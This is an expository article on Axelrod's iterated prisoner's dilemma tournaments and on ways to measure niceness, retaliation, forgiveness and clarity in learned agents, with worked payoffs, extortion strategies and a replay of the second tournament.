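# Axelrod's criteria for robust cooperation as tests of how learned AI agents treat unfamiliar partners

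## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's two tournaments

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the repeated version, the same two players meet over many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for playing the repeated game and ran them against each other in two tournaments, published in 1980. He credited the winner's success to four properties: it was nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. People wrote those programs, but many agents now learn their behaviour, and it is an open question whether the same four properties, measured on a learned agent, predict that it will cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

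### The game

Axelrod used the payoffs below in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Each payoff goes to the player whose move labels the row. T, R, P and S are the usual shorthand for the payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Player defects | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the partner cooperates, a player earns 3 (R) by cooperating and 5 (T) by defecting. If the partner defects, the player earns 0 (S) by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection therefore dominates, meaning that it earns more whatever the partner does. But if both players reason this way, each gets 1 when both could have had 3. The definition also requires R to exceed the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that the players cannot escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other.

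Repeating the game does not encourage cooperation if both players know which round is last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the final round, because there are no later rounds to influence. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning fails when the players do not know when the game will end. Axelrod represented the weight of the next round relative to the current one with a number w between 0 and 1, which combines the chance that there will be a next round with how much less a player values later payoffs. One point in every round is then worth 1 + w + w² + ... = 1/(1 − w). At w = 0.9 that is 10 points, so unbroken mutual cooperation, at 3 points per round, is worth 30.

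Once w is high enough, no strategy is best against every partner. The best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect from the start. But the best reply to a "permanent retaliator", who cooperates until the other player defects and never cooperates again, is never to defect, provided w is above 1/2. These replies differ on the first move, before the player has seen anything the partner does. Any judgment of how good a strategy is therefore has to specify the partners it will meet.

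In Axelrod's version of the game, players recognise each other and remember their shared history, but they cannot make binding promises, walk away, or find out how their partner has treated anyone else.

### The first tournament

Axelrod received fourteen entries, mostly from people who had published on game theory. The entrants worked in psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology. Axelrod added a fifteenth program, Random, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod repeated the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance on the scores. He ranked the programs by their average points per game. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

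Tit for Tat won with an average of 504 points. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted it, and it was the simplest program entered. It cooperated on the first move, then copied its partner's previous move.

The clearest pattern in the results was that nice programs did best. A program was nice if it was never the first to defect, though Axelrod allowed defections in the last couple of moves. The top eight programs were all nice, and the other seven were not. The nice programs averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs scored well partly because so many of the other entrants were also nice. Two nice programs get about 600 points each when they play each other, and each nice program in this field played eight of its fifteen pairings against nice partners, counting its own copy.

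The nice programs' rankings depended on how they responded to partners who defected. The lowest-ranked was the one that retaliated permanently. A game between Tit for Tat and a program called Joss shows how retaliation can prolong conflict. Joss followed the same strategy as Tit for Tat, except that it defected a tenth of the time after its partner had cooperated. It did this on the sixth move. Tit for Tat retaliated on the seventh, Joss retaliated on the eighth, and the two kept defecting alternately. After Joss made a second unprovoked defection on move 25, neither program cooperated again. Tit for Tat finished with 236 points and Joss with 241.

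Axelrod found three programs that would have beaten Tit for Tat in this field. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row and would have averaged 532. Another was a revised version of Downing, the entry that came nearest to learning. Downing kept running estimates of how often its partner cooperated after its own cooperation and after its own defection, then chose whatever it estimated would give the best long-run score. Its starting assumption was that partners would not respond to its moves, so it defected on its first two. Many partners punished it, and it finished tenth. With a more optimistic starting assumption, it would have averaged 542 and won easily.

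### The second tournament

For the second round, Axelrod sent every entrant a detailed analysis of the first, including programs that would have won it if entered. The field grew to 62 entries from six countries, plus Random. Most entrants were computer hobbyists. The rules let anyone submit any program, including somebody else's, yet only Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat.

Axelrod also kept players from knowing which round would be the last. Under the announced rules, each game had a 0.00346 chance of ending after any given move, equivalent to w = 0.99654. In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths at random beforehand (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves) and used them for every pair. The games averaged 151 moves, so full cooperation earned each player an average of 453 points.

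Tit for Tat won again, but narrowly, with 434.73 points against 433.88 for the runner-up. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) replayed the surviving programs 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, and Tit for Tat came first in about 63 per cent of the runs.

Nice programs again tended to score well, though with more exceptions. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen. Across all programs, the correlation between niceness and score was 0.58. Forgiveness was less successful. Tit for Two Tats, which would have won the first tournament, came twenty-fourth in the second. Two versions of the improved Downing finished in the bottom half.

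Axelrod's explanation is that entrants drew different lessons from the first report. Some concluded that they should be nice and forgiving. Others concluded that if everyone else was going to be nice and forgiving, they could gain by taking advantage. A program called Tester defected on the first move to see how its partner would respond. If the partner ever defected, Tester cooperated as an apology and then played Tit for Tat; otherwise it defected every other move. Tit for Two Tats never retaliated against this, because it responds only to two defections in a row. Another program, Tranquilizer, cooperated for a dozen or two dozen moves before trying a defection. Neither did well overall (they came forty-sixth and twenty-seventh), because many partners retaliated. But they lowered the scores of the easygoing programs, and they are the main evidence for Axelrod's claim that a strategy should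 retaliate promptly.

To check whether the win depended on the mix of entries, Axelrod built six hypothetical tournaments, each giving five times the weight to one part of the field. Tit for Tat won five and came second in the sixth. These variants reweight the same 63 programs, so they are better evidence of how Tit for Tat performs when the proportions of the field change than of how it performs against kinds of opponents nobody had thought to submit.

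### When successful strategies spread

Axelrod then simulated what would happen if people kept running the tournament and copied the successful programs. Each program's share of the next generation was proportional to its current share multiplied by its current score. The eleven lowest-ranked programs shrank to half their original numbers within five generations, and by the fiftieth the bottom third of programs had almost disappeared.

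The most instructive case is a program by Paul Harrington, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice. It played a version of Tit for Tat but defected on move 37, and then more and more often unless the partner retaliated at once. Its share grew for about 200 generations, but it owed its score to weak programs that did not retaliate at once. Those programs were disappearing, and by generation 1,000 Harrington's had disappeared too. Tit for Tat held first place throughout and was still growing faster than any other program at the end.

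Axelrod called this an ecological simulation rather than an evolutionary one because no new strategies enter. That restriction matters for learned agents, since learning may well produce strategies that nobody submitted.

### Axelrod's explanation

Axelrod attributed the success of Tit for Tat to its "combination of being nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear", and explained what each property does. Niceness keeps a player out of unnecessary trouble. Retaliation discourages a partner who tries defecting from continuing. Forgiveness, the tendency to cooperate again after the partner has defected, helps restore mutual cooperation. Clarity lets the partner work out how Tit for Tat will respond to its moves, and so see that cooperating is the best reply.

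The evidence for the four properties is uneven. Niceness is supported by a correlation and a striking pattern in the rankings. The case for retaliation rests on a few challengers such as Tester, and the right amount of forgiveness changed from one tournament to the next, as Axelrod acknowledged. Clarity has the least direct support. Short programs did no better on average than long ones, although a short program is not necessarily easy for a partner to read. Axelrod's argument for clarity also requires partners to think they are likely to meet Tit for Tat, recognise it when they do, and see that exploiting it will not work. Every entrant in the second tournament had already read about Tit for Tat. An agent that behaves just as clearly may gain nothing from it if its partner is not looking for a pattern. All four properties need exact definitions before anyone can measure them in a learned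 agent.

Axelrod also turned the findings into four suggestions. Two of them, not to defect first and to reciprocate both cooperation and defection, restate the properties, and the other two go beyond them.

"Don't be envious" means that a player should not judge its score against its partner's. Axelrod had pairs of students play for several dozen moves, telling them to score as many points as they could and that the other student's score did not matter. They compared scores anyway, somebody defected to get ahead, and the game deteriorated. A player should instead compare its score with what another player could have earned against the same partner. Tit for Tat cannot outscore its partner in a game, because it never defects more often than the partner does. It won both tournaments by scoring well in many games that it tied or narrowly lost.

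A tournament measures each program's own average payoff, which can rank programs differently from the amount of cooperation they bring about. In the replay by Knight and colleagues, a program called Champion cooperated on about 95 per cent of its moves and Tit for Tat on about 92 per cent, yet Champion came twelfth.

"Don't be too clever" covers several mistakes. A program can be so complicated that its partner cannot tell it from a random one, in which case the partner has no reason to cooperate. It can threaten so severe a punishment, as the permanent retaliator does, that one slip ends cooperation for the rest of the game. Or it can calculate its best response without allowing for how its partner will react to its moves, which can lead to endless mutual defection.

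### Robust, stable, and able to get started

Axelrod asked three questions about strategies such as Tit for Tat: whether a strategy can thrive among many different strategies (robustness), whether it can resist a newcomer who plays something else once everybody uses it (stability), and whether it can get a foothold where almost nobody cooperates (initial viability). The tournaments address only robustness. The other two questions require algebra.

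A newcomer invades a population if it scores more against the natives than the natives score against each other. A strategy is collectively stable if no other strategy can invade it. When everyone plays Tit for Tat, everyone cooperates, and each player's total is R/(1 − w). To invade, a newcomer would have to score more than that against Tit for Tat.

Tit for Tat's next move depends only on its partner's last move, so a newcomer always faces a player that is about to either cooperate or defect. The best reply can use one fixed move for each of these two situations, which leaves three strategies to compare: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. A newcomer that always cooperates only matches the score of the Tit for Tat players already in the population.

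Always defecting earns T once and P ever after, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). This is no better than R/(1 − w) when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Alternating earns T, S, T, S and so on, for a total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). This is no better than R/(1 − w) when

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which here is (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

Tit for Tat is collectively stable when w is at least as large as both numbers, so the threshold with these payoffs is 2/3. At w = 0.9, a player facing Tit for Tat gets 30 points by cooperating, 26.3 by alternating and 14 by always defecting. At w = 0.3, cooperating earns the least, with 4.3 points compared with 5.4 for always defecting and 5.5 for alternating.

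Stability is a weaker point in a strategy's favor than it sounds. Always defecting is collectively stable at every value of w, since nobody gains by cooperating alone among defectors. And because of the tie noted above, players who cooperate unconditionally could drift into a population of Tit for Tat without making anyone worse off, at least until an exploiter arrived. For a nice strategy to be stable, it must have some chance of defecting in response to the partner's very first defection. This is a weaker requirement than Axelrod's "retaliatory", which means defecting immediately in return.

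A lone Tit for Tat player cannot start cooperation among defectors, but a few who sometimes meet each other can. With w = 0.9 again, two defectors get 10 points each from their whole relationship. Tit for Tat gets 9 against a defector, because it loses the first round and then defects too. Two Tit for Tat players get 30 each. If a share p of a Tit for Tat player's meetings are with other Tit for Tat players, its average is 30p + 9(1 − p). This exceeds the defectors' 10 when p is greater than 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

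With these payoffs the general formula is p > (1 − w)/(3 − w), and it is very sensitive to w. If w is only 0.5, more than a fifth of meetings must be with other Tit for Tat players. At the second tournament's value of w, about one meeting in 580 suffices. (Axelrod wrote that one in a thousand would be enough, which is slightly too generous.)

The calculation assumes that the newcomers meet each other more often than they would by chance, since at first they are a negligible part of the population. When w = 0.9, once they make up more than 1/17 of the population, they do better than the defectors even if players are paired at random. Each pair still plays a long game together rather than a single round.

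### Agents that learn, and two kinds of unfamiliar partner

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. Rapoport wrote the policy Tit for Tat himself, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns its policy by playing. The agent starts with some policy, often close to random, and receives a numerical reward, which in this game is usually its own payoff. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that choices leading to more reward become more likely. If the agent remembers only the last round, its policy can consist of just five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A neural network can use far more of the history but is much harder to interpret.

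What such an agent learns depends on whom it plays. It can train against a fixed set of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes a search against more than 170 fixed opponents, using algorithms that test many strategies and build new ones from the best scorers. The agent can also train through self-play, against copies of itself or against agents learning beside it. Its partner then changes as it does, and no designer chooses what behaviour it will see. Two copies might learn to cooperate reliably through a routine that no outsider would recognise.

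"Unfamiliar" can therefore mean two different things. The agent may never have faced the partner's strategy in training, though the two may now play hundreds of rounds together. Or the two may have no shared history and probably won't meet again, even if the agent regularly faced the partner's strategy in training. Retaliation and forgiveness can affect the outcome of a long game with a new kind of partner, but not of a single meeting with a stranger, where each player makes only one move and w is zero or close to it, far below the 2/3 needed to make Tit for Tat stable.

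In Axelrod's tournaments, programs played against partners that were partly unfamiliar in the first sense. Entrants wrote their programs without seeing the rival entries, although those in the second round knew a good deal about what to expect. Every game lasted at least 63 moves, so the tournaments did not test how programs treat strangers they meet only once. Axelrod advised that if the other player is unlikely to be seen again, "defecting right away is better than being nice". A chapter he wrote with the biologist William Hamilton gives the example of territorial birds, which meet their neighbours constantly and strangers hardly ever. Males react much more aggressively to an unfamiliar male's song than to a neighbour's.

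## How to measure niceness, retaliation, forgiveness and clarity in an agent

Axelrod could read the rules of the programs in his tournaments, so he knew that Tit for Tat was nice. Researchers studying a trained neural network have to infer from its moves whether it is nice, retaliatory, forgiving or clear.

### Five probabilities

Measurement usually starts with the five cooperation probabilities that describe a policy with a one-round memory. The previous round's outcome is written with the agent's own move first, so p(CD) is the probability that the agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected.

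| Strategy | First round | p(CC) | p(CD) | p(DC) | p(DD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim Trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Generous Tit for Tat copies its partner's last move but overlooks a defection one time in three. Win-Stay Lose-Shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and changes it if the move earned 0 or 1. Grim Trigger defects forever once its partner defects. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, describe most of these strategies with the same five numbers, but they use a variable q, between 0 and 1, for Generous Tit for Tat's chance of overlooking a defection.

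Let q be the probability that the agent cooperates after its partner defects. With Axelrod's payoffs, 1/3 is the largest q that does not reward cheating in a long game. Suppose the partner alternates between defecting and cooperating. When it defects, it has just cooperated, so the agent cooperates and the partner earns 5. When it cooperates, it has just defected, so the agent cooperates with probability q and the partner earns 3q on average. The partner therefore averages (5 + 3q)/2 per round, which exceeds the 3 points from steady cooperation once q is above 1/3. Constant defection earns the partner an average of 1 + 4q per round, which exceeds 3 only when q is above 1/2.

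An agent is nice exactly when its opening probability and p(CC) are both 1, because every past round is CC until somebody defects. Five of the six strategies in the table qualify. A learned policy may fall slightly short of 1, and small shortfalls add up over many rounds: an agent with p(CC) = 0.99 has only a 13.5 per cent chance of getting through 200 rounds with a constant cooperator without defecting. Reporting p(CC) is therefore more informative than reporting only whether the agent is nice. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses a looser definition, under which an agent is nice if it begins by cooperating. Joss, with its p(CC) of 0.9, would pass that test. In a single-round meeting with a stranger, the opening probability is the only one of the five numbers that affects what the agent does.

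Retaliation can be measured as p(CC) − p(CD), which is how much a partner's defection lowers the chance that the agent cooperates next. Tit for Tat, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and Grim Trigger all score 1, Generous Tit for Tat scores 2/3, and Always Cooperate and Always Defect score 0. The simpler measure 1 − p(CD), the chance that the agent defects after a betrayal, would give Always Defect a score of 1 even though it defects whatever its partner does.

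Even this measure covers only the first response. Win-Stay Lose-Shift defects after being betrayed, but returns to cooperating after one round of mutual defection. A partner who always defects therefore scores 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, averaging 3 per round, the same as mutual cooperation. If later rounds count for even slightly less than earlier ones, the defector scores more than it would through mutual cooperation, because the 5 comes first. A test for retaliation should therefore include partners who keep defecting.

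### Two meanings of forgiveness

Axelrod informally describes forgiveness as cooperating again after the partner has defected, which covers two different situations. In the first, the partner has just defected while the agent cooperated, and p(CD) is the chance that the agent cooperates anyway. In the second, the agent has since retaliated and the partner has gone back to cooperating, and p(DC) is the chance that the agent then cooperates too.

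Axelrod used "forgiving" in both senses. He called Tit for Two Tats more forgiving than Tit for Tat because it does not punish isolated defections, which concerns p(CD). He also called Tit for Tat forgiving because it punishes once and then lets the matter drop, which concerns p(DC). Later authors often choose the second meaning. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, define forgiveness as the ability to cooperate after a DC round and use "generous" as a separate term. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* likewise has an agent resume cooperation "after an opponent reforms". Lerer and Peysakhovich describe forgiveness as trying to return to mutual cooperation, which an agent could do in either way.

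The definition of forgiveness matters when predicting cooperation from these properties. If forgiveness means p(CD), it is the reverse of retaliation, so no agent can score highly on both. Axelrod praised Tit for Tat for combining the two, which makes sense only if forgiveness means p(DC), where Tit for Tat scores 1. Calling p(CD) "generosity" and keeping "forgiveness" for p(DC) is clearer.

DC is still ambiguous, because an agent can reach it either by punishing a partner who then returns to cooperation or by defecting on a partner who had done nothing wrong. Cooperating next is forgiveness in the first case and closer to an apology in the second, but a policy based only on the last round must respond the same way to both. Win-Stay Lose-Shift has a p(DC) of 0. If it defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and keeps defecting for the rest of the game. Two copies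 of Win-Stay Lose-Shift recover quickly from the same mistake, because both cooperate after a round of mutual defection. Neither p(CD) nor p(DC) alone determines whether a pair will return to cooperation.

### Inserting defections

When two nice agents play each other, every round is CC. They never use their other three probabilities, so those games contain no information about retaliation or forgiveness, however long they last. A pair of Tit for Tat players, a pair of Grim Triggers and a pair of unconditional cooperators all produce the same record. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that two Grim Triggers earn what two cooperators earn, although a Grim Trigger would not cooperate in every situation. A high rate of cooperation in self-play is therefore good evidence that an agent is nice toward its own copy, but it doesn't show how the agent handles conflict.

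To learn more, the experimenter has to cause a defection. The simplest way is to let two copies of the agent settle into cooperation, override one copy's move in a single round so that it defects, and let both respond to the move actually played. The table shows the results for strategies from the list above, with the overridden copy's move written first.

| Both copies play | Rounds from the slip onward | Cooperation returns | Points lost by the pair |
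|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | DC, CD, DC, CD, ... | never | 1 per round |
| Generous Tit for Tat | DC, then a 1/3 chance of CC each round | 3 rounds after the slip, on average | 3 on average |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | DC, DD, CC | 2 rounds after the slip | 5 |
| Grim Trigger | DC, DD, DD, ... | never | 4 per round after the slip |
| Always Cooperate | DC, CC | next round | 1 |

The two Tit for Tat players take turns punishing each other for ever. Each gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. Joss set off the same echo in Axelrod's first tournament, but here a single accident is enough to start it, and neither player is trying to exploit the other. Two Generous Tit for Tat players also start alternating, but whichever has just suffered a defection cooperates anyway with probability 1/3, which restores mutual cooperation. The chance that they are still alternating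 ten rounds after the accident is (2/3)^10, or under 2 per cent.

Win-Stay Lose-Shift recovers after one round of mutual defection. The copy that slipped earned 5, so it defects again, and the other earned 0, so it switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. Grim Trigger never recovers, and each copy earns 1 point a round from then on.

The test can also show which copy loses points after a slip. With Win-Stay Lose-Shift, the copy that slipped earns 5 and then 1, the same 6 points it would have earned from two rounds of mutual cooperation, while the other copy loses 5 points. With Generous Tit for Tat at q = 1/3, on average the copy that slipped also loses nothing and its partner loses 3 points. An agent may therefore recover well from slips and still give its partner little reason to avoid them.

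Besides defecting once, the test partner can defect several times and then return to cooperating, or defect in every round. It can also move at random, which quickly produces all four outcomes, but a learned agent may give up on cooperating with a random partner. Downing, the program that estimated how its partners responded, was designed to defect against anyone who seemed unresponsive, so random play would make it look harsher than it was toward a responsive partner who defected once. Inserting defections into an otherwise cooperative game avoids this problem but requires more games. A hundred inserted defections are enough to estimate p(CD) with a standard error of 0.05 or less.

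### Agents that remember more than one round

The five probabilities completely describe a policy that depends only on the last round. For any other policy, they are averages that can change with the partner. Tit for Two Tats, for example, never retaliates against a partner who defects every other round, so its measured p(CD) is 1. Against a constant defector, it cooperates after the first defection but defects in every round after the second. It has been in the CD situation twice and cooperated after one of them, so its measured p(CD) is 1/2.

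*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proves that when a player with a long memory meets one who remembers only the last round, the scores are the same as if the first player had used a one-round policy, obtained by averaging its behaviour over the older history. The averages therefore reproduce the scores against the partner the agent was measured with, but a new partner can bring about different histories and so different averages. This limits their use for predicting how an agent will treat partners it has never met, and is a reason to measure the agent against several kinds of partner.

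### Clarity depends on who is watching

Niceness, retaliation and forgiveness can in principle be defined from the agent's policy alone, but clarity also depends on what a partner can work out. Knight and colleagues, restating Axelrod's list, use "simple" instead of clear, meaning easy to understand and implement. Simplicity in this sense is a property of a program and can be judged by reading it. A partner usually sees only the agent's moves, and how much it can learn from them depends on its memory, its expectations and its own actions.

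The partner's own moves matter because of the problem with nice agents described above. A partner who always cooperates will never discover whether it is facing Tit for Tat, Win-Stay Lose-Shift, Grim Trigger or Always Cooperate. But if it plays C, D, C, D in the first four rounds, the agent's moves in rounds three to five give the answer:

- Always Cooperate plays C, C, C.
- Tit for Tat plays D, C, D.
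- Win-Stay Lose-Shift plays D, D, C.
- Grim Trigger plays D, D, D.

Two defections are enough to tell these four apart, provided the partner already knows that they are the only candidates. This test loses the partner few points against Tit for Tat but many against Grim Trigger, which will never cooperate again. Strategies with random elements are harder to identify. To distinguish Generous Tit for Tat from Tit for Tat, the partner has to see it overlook a defection, and must defect eight times to bring the chance of missing this below 5 per cent. By this measure, Generous Tit for Tat trades some clarity for quick recovery.

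One way to measure clarity is to show an observer a fixed number of rounds, then score its predictions of how the agent would respond if the partner cooperated and if the partner defected. Predicting only the agent's next move is not enough, because Always Defect is perfectly predictable but gives partners no reason to cooperate. Another way is to freeze the agent's policy, let a new learner play against it, and count the rounds until the learner cooperates steadily. This is closer to Axelrod's reason for valuing clarity. Either result applies only to the observer or learner tested, since an agent that is clear to a learning algorithm after thousands of rounds could still baffle a person who plays sixty.

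### Extortion as a hard case

Press and Dyson discovered a family of strategies that puts all these measures under strain. An extortionate strategy makes cooperation its partner's best reply while taking the larger share of the gains. In the long run it enforces the relation

(own score − P) = χ × (partner's score − P),

whatever the partner does. Both scores are averages per round, P is the 1 point that each player gets from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor, a number greater than 1. When χ is 3, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always three times its partner's.

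Their example for χ = 3 has p(CC) = 11/13, p(CD) = 1/2, p(DC) = 7/26 and p(DD) = 0. These numbers come from the extortioner's gain over P minus three times its partner's gain, calculated for each outcome.

| Outcome | Own gain − 3 × partner's gain | Chance of changing move next round |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 4/26, to defection |
| CD | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 13/26, to defection |
| DC | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/26, to cooperation |
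| DD | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

The extortioner's chance of changing its move is proportional to the size of the imbalance. It can leave cooperation only after a negative imbalance and leave defection only after a positive one. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also treats the four probabilities as rates of switching between the two moves, which makes the result easy to prove. A player cannot switch from C to D twice without switching back, so over a long game the two kinds of switch occur equally often. The negative and positive imbalances therefore cancel out, and the extortioner's average gain is three times its partner's. The partner's behaviour affects how often each outcome occurs, but it cannot change this balance.

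The partner can still control how much the two players earn in total. If it always defects, both end up with 1 point a round. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the partner gets about 1.91 points a round while the extortioner gets about 3.73. Both players score highest when the partner cooperates fully.

This strategy is not nice, since it defects after about 15 per cent of mutually cooperative rounds. It is mildly retaliatory, because a betrayal lowers its chance of cooperating from 11/13 to 1/2. Its p(CD) of 1/2 is higher than Generous Tit for Tat's 1/3, so measuring forgiveness by p(CD) alone would rank the extortioner as more forgiving. Its p(DC) is low, at about 0.27, and it never cooperates after mutual defection. Two copies playing each other therefore end up defecting for ever, even if no experimenter intervenes.

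Tit for Tat belongs to the same mathematical family. Setting χ to 1 and making the responses as strong as possible gives exactly its probabilities of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Both strategies tie their own score to their partner's, and both make full cooperation the best long-run reply. But they divide the payoffs differently, so a strategy that responds to its partner can divide them fairly or very unfairly. Of the four properties, niceness separates the two cases most sharply.

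Clarity can even help the extortioner. Press and Dyson simulated a fixed extortioner with χ = 5 against a partner that repeatedly adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, the extortioner ended up with its maximum of 3.94 points a round and the partner with 1.59. They note that a partner who realises the extortioner might change its strategy may instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope of better terms.

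Experiments with people give some support to the idea that clarity belongs to the pair, since a fixed strategy drew different amounts of cooperation depending on its partner's knowledge and experience. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an early laboratory study by Hilbe and colleagues in which people played against extortionate and generous programs. People cooperated half as often with the extortioners, and the generous programs earned more. A follow-up experiment varied the length of the game and what people knew about their opponent. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion did better than generosity when people knew they were playing a computer and had 500 rounds in which to learn. People cooperated less with the extortioner when the game lasted 60 rounds or when they did not know what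 they were playing.

A learned policy is unlikely to satisfy the extortion equation exactly. Glynatsi and colleagues use an error score to measure how closely a strategy's behaviour approximates it. They use this score alongside the conditional cooperation probabilities and compare such measures with tournament rank. Extortion is worth checking for, but a learner that seeks a high score will not necessarily learn to extort. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, calculated the best replies to sets of opponents that remember only the previous round and found that these replies were often not extortionate.

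### Three outcomes to predict

Whether the extortioner does well depends on how success is measured, so anyone who claims that a property "works" has to say which outcome they mean. One outcome is the agent's own score averaged over a stated set of partners, which Axelrod's tournaments used to rank strategies. Another is the rate of mutual cooperation, the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. This can be lower than the partner's own rate of cooperation. When the χ = 3 extortioner meets a fully compliant partner, the partner cooperates in 100 per cent of rounds, but both players cooperate in only 64 per cent. The third is safety from exploitation, or how badly the agent can do against a partner who tries to take advantage of it.

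The next table gives one simple test of each. The scores are long-run averages per round. In the first two tests, an experimenter makes the agent, or one of its copies, defect once.

| Strategy | Own score against Always Cooperate | Cooperation between two copies | Own score and partner's score against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 3 | half the moves, never together | 1 and 1 |
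| Generous Tit for Tat | 3 | recovers | 0.67 and 2.33 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 5 | recovers | 0.5 and 3 |
| Grim Trigger | 5 | ends | 1 and 1 |
| Always Cooperate | 3 | recovers | 0 and 5 |
| Always Defect | 5 | never starts | 1 and 1 |
| Extortioner, χ = 3 | 3.73 | ends | 1 and 1 |

Always Defect is a convenient partner for testing safety, but it doesn't expose every agent's weakness. Tit for Two Tats soon stops cooperating with it, and both then get 1 point a round. If the partner defects every other round, Tit for Two Tats keeps cooperating and averages 1.5 points a round while the partner averages 4. A thorough test would train a new agent to exploit the one being tested.

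Every strategy in the table whose copies recover from a slip can be exploited by a constant defector. Murase and Baek call a strategy efficient if two copies keep cooperating despite rare errors, and defensible if no partner can outscore it in the long run. They show that none of the 16 deterministic strategies with a one-round memory is both. With two rounds of memory, 8 out of 65,536 are. With three rounds, a supercomputer search found about 7 trillion out of 18 quintillion.

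One of these, CAPRI, follows five rules: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment after defecting by mistake, punish a partner's defection once, take any chance to escape from mutual defection, and otherwise defect. If one of two CAPRI players defects by mistake, the rounds go DC, CD, CC. The player at fault cooperates while the other punishes it, and each loses one point compared with unbroken cooperation. CAPRI can be safe as well as quick to recover because its moves depend on who defected first, which the five probabilities leave out. After this mistake, CAPRI's measured p(DC) is 1, but it mostly defects against a partner whose moves fit none of the first four rules, and the same measurement would then make it look unforgiving.

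## Whether the tournament findings hold with other opponents and with errors

Axelrod based his case for the four properties on two sets of programs, which played without errors and with one set of payoffs. Researchers have since varied all these conditions. Nice programs have still done well in most error-free tournaments, but Tit for Tat usually does not finish first when most of the opponents are new or errors sometimes change a move.

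### Replaying the second tournament

The Fortran code for all 63 programs in the second tournament survives, though the final version of the program that ran the tournament does not. Knight and colleagues got the code working on modern computers without rewriting the strategies, then ran the tournament 25,000 times using Axelrod's five game lengths. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, and seven other programs shared the rest. The runs differed only in the random choices that some programs make, so Axelrod's single run could easily have produced another winner.

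Borufsen's program normally plays much like Tit for Tat, but it tries to break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves, it checks how often its partner has cooperated and starts defecting if the partner seems to be playing randomly or mostly defecting. It averaged 2.861 points a round in the replay, compared with 2.878 for Tit for Tat.

Forty of the 63 programs finished in a different place than in 1980, but most moved by three places or fewer. The program Champion fell from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues had fixed a bug in its code, a counter that did not reset between games, but they could not tell whether the bug had affected Axelrod's results.

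On average, the programs cooperated on 75 per cent of their moves. Only those in the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Many entrants had written programs that resembled Tit for Tat or cooperated with it, which made it easier for a reciprocating program to score well.

### Adding new opponents

Knight and colleagues then asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They took 209 strategies from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library, and considered every way of adding one, two, three or four of them to the original field, which gives almost 79 million tournaments. They played all 272 original and added strategies against each other and recombined the scores instead of simulating each tournament separately.

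| New entrants | Tit for Tat wins | Borufsen's program wins | A new entrant wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

The scores in this table are averages over 250 repetitions, which removes most of the effect of chance. With scores averaged this way, Tit for Tat would almost certainly win the original tournament too, so the new entrants caused it to lose some tournaments. The difference between 63 and 85 per cent therefore does not show that one extra entrant raised Tit for Tat's chances.

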